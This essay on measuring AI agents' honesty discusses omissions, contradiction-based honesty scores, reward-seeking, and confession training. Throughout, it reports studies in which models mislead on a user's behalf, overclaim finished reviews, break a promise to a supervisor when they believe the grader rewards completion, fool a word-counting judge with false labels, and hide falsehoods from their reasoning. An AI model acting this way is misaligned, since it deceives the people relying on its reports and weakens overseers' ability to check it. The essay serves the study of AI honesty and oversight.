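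Whether omissions are dishonest depends on the definition. Ren and colleagues exclude them, as do Xiao and colleagues. This keeps their tests clear because they need to judge only explicit claims. Taraz and colleagues count an agent as deceptive if it systematically tries to make another agent believe something false, by any means. In their simulation, 41 agents made false claims, while 66 misled others with true statements alone, for example by presenting a genuine consideration as the real reason for a choice.

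Someone who relies on a report needs the broader definition, which counts omissions. In OverclaimBench, runs with omissions missed 42.0% of the planted defects, and their reports didn't mention that files were unread. But an omission is weaker evidence about the agent's motives, since the agent may have thought the missing information didn't matter.

### For and against keeping an honesty score

An overseer could add up an agent's contradictions and call the total an honesty score. Contradictions are easy to count, and the overseer doesn't need a theory about what the agent believed. The score is useful even if the agent is only careless, because its reports still need checking. An overseer who can't see the agent's reasoning and waits for proof of a lie might never act on a long run of false reports.

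An honesty score based on contradictions would measure reliability rather than honesty. In the three-way calculation, most agents with a contradiction are careless, so calling them dishonest would usually be wrong. Like a trust score, it would also reward an agent for replacing overclaims with omissions.

Honesty may also vary too much between situations for one number to describe it. In a second experiment, Taraz and colleagues gave Alice's agent a possible excuse, a colleague's request that could be moved but clashed with the only time Bob could meet. GPT-5.6-sol presented the request as a fixed commitment in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main experiment. Kimi K3 rarely used the excuse, but all of its agents had misled others in the main experiment. Stricter confidentiality instructions in the second experiment may explain part of GPT-5.6-sol's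 change.

The researchers also ran a version in which Alice had no objection to Bob. Her agent then usually tried to move the colleague's request. This comparison is better evidence about honesty than a count of false statements, because carelessness is a poor explanation for a false statement that disappears when the motive is removed.

### When the score becomes a reward

Developers might use an honesty score to train the next version of a model, and training may already be part of the reason agents overclaim. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders may have rewarded reports that looked complete over honest admissions of a gap. They also raise the possibility that training tasks were easy enough for models to do everything they reported, so the models never had to learn the difference between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. An agent with that history might overclaim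 without intending to deceive.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's honesty depends on what it thinks its grader wants. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then given a coding task it could finish only by breaking that promise.

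| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on the grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test that pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports.

This matters for honesty scores because an overseer who rewards honesty is also a grader. Good behavior is most informative when the agent expects no reward for it. Suppose we compare late o3 with a fully honest agent that would keep its promise 95% of the time, whatever the grader wanted. If both agents believe that the grader rewards honesty, a kept promise favors the honest agent by 95 to 91, which is almost no evidence. If both believe that it rewards completion, the ratio is 95 to 13, or about 7 to 1 (calculated here).

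Pressure to be honest can also hide the evidence of dishonesty. When Taraz and colleagues added the instruction "never lie on Alice's behalf", about 30 agents in 100 made false claims, the same as without it, but the number that did so without acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning rose from 9 to 16. The effect is small and came from a prompt, but training could do the same. Xiao and colleagues warn that training a model directly against its reasoning text may lead it to obscure its reasoning.

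Rewarding honest answers can keep a model honest through training if the reward is large enough. Let *b* be the reward for a claim that nobody checks, *r* the reward for an honest answer that a checker confirms, and *p* the chance that the checker confirms it. As a first approximation, Bottman and Oblomkov predict that honesty survives training if *pr* > *b*, and honesty had not collapsed at the end of any of their runs above this threshold. In a file review, suppose an unchecked claim of completeness earns 1 point and a checker can confirm 70% of honest admissions from the logs. A confirmed admission must then earn more than about 1.43 points (calculated here).

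Too large a reward causes the opposite problem. When *pr* was three times *b*, two small coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy. Similarly, an overseer who rewards admissions too heavily could lead agents to say they skipped files they had read.

### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to correct o3's false claims about its own actions by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that work. The models' reports were still misleading in 93.6% of incomplete reviews.

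OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes another approach, in which the model follows its main answer with a confession that lists what the instructions required and whether the answer complied. A separate judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and nothing in it affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another by admitting it.

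Even a judge that a model can fool may be good enough to make honesty the model's better strategy. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that could get away with a false denial half the time. Admitting the truth is the better strategy if the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time. Admissions should be easy to verify, because the model can show what it did.

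One experiment supported this idea. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and a judge that was bad at counting words graded both the answer and the confession. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling its sentences with false word counts. Its confessions still became more accurate, and eventually it admitted nearly every failure.

In OpenAI's tests on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, the model broke its instructions and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, including those in which the model complied. If, for example, the model broke its instructions in 20% of cases, it didn't confess to 22% of its violations.

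Most of the missed confessions came from genuine confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't noticed. A model with this training might therefore be less likely to be lying if it denies a violation. Suppose that after a contradiction, a deceptive agent trained this way would confess 90% of the time and the other two kinds 40% of the time. At these assumed rates, a confession would raise the probability of deception from 19% to 34%, and a denial would lower it to 4%. An overseer shouldn't apply this reasoning to a model without the training, which may repeat its false claim.

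Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly about the problems it is asked about and never mention others. In many of their tests of whether hints or biases had influenced an answer, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the model's reasoning text. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, and the experiments were small.

An honesty score could also undermine the method. Overseers can expect honest confessions because confessing carries no penalty. If an overseer adds confessions to the agent's record, and developers later use that record in training, admitting a violation carries a penalty again.
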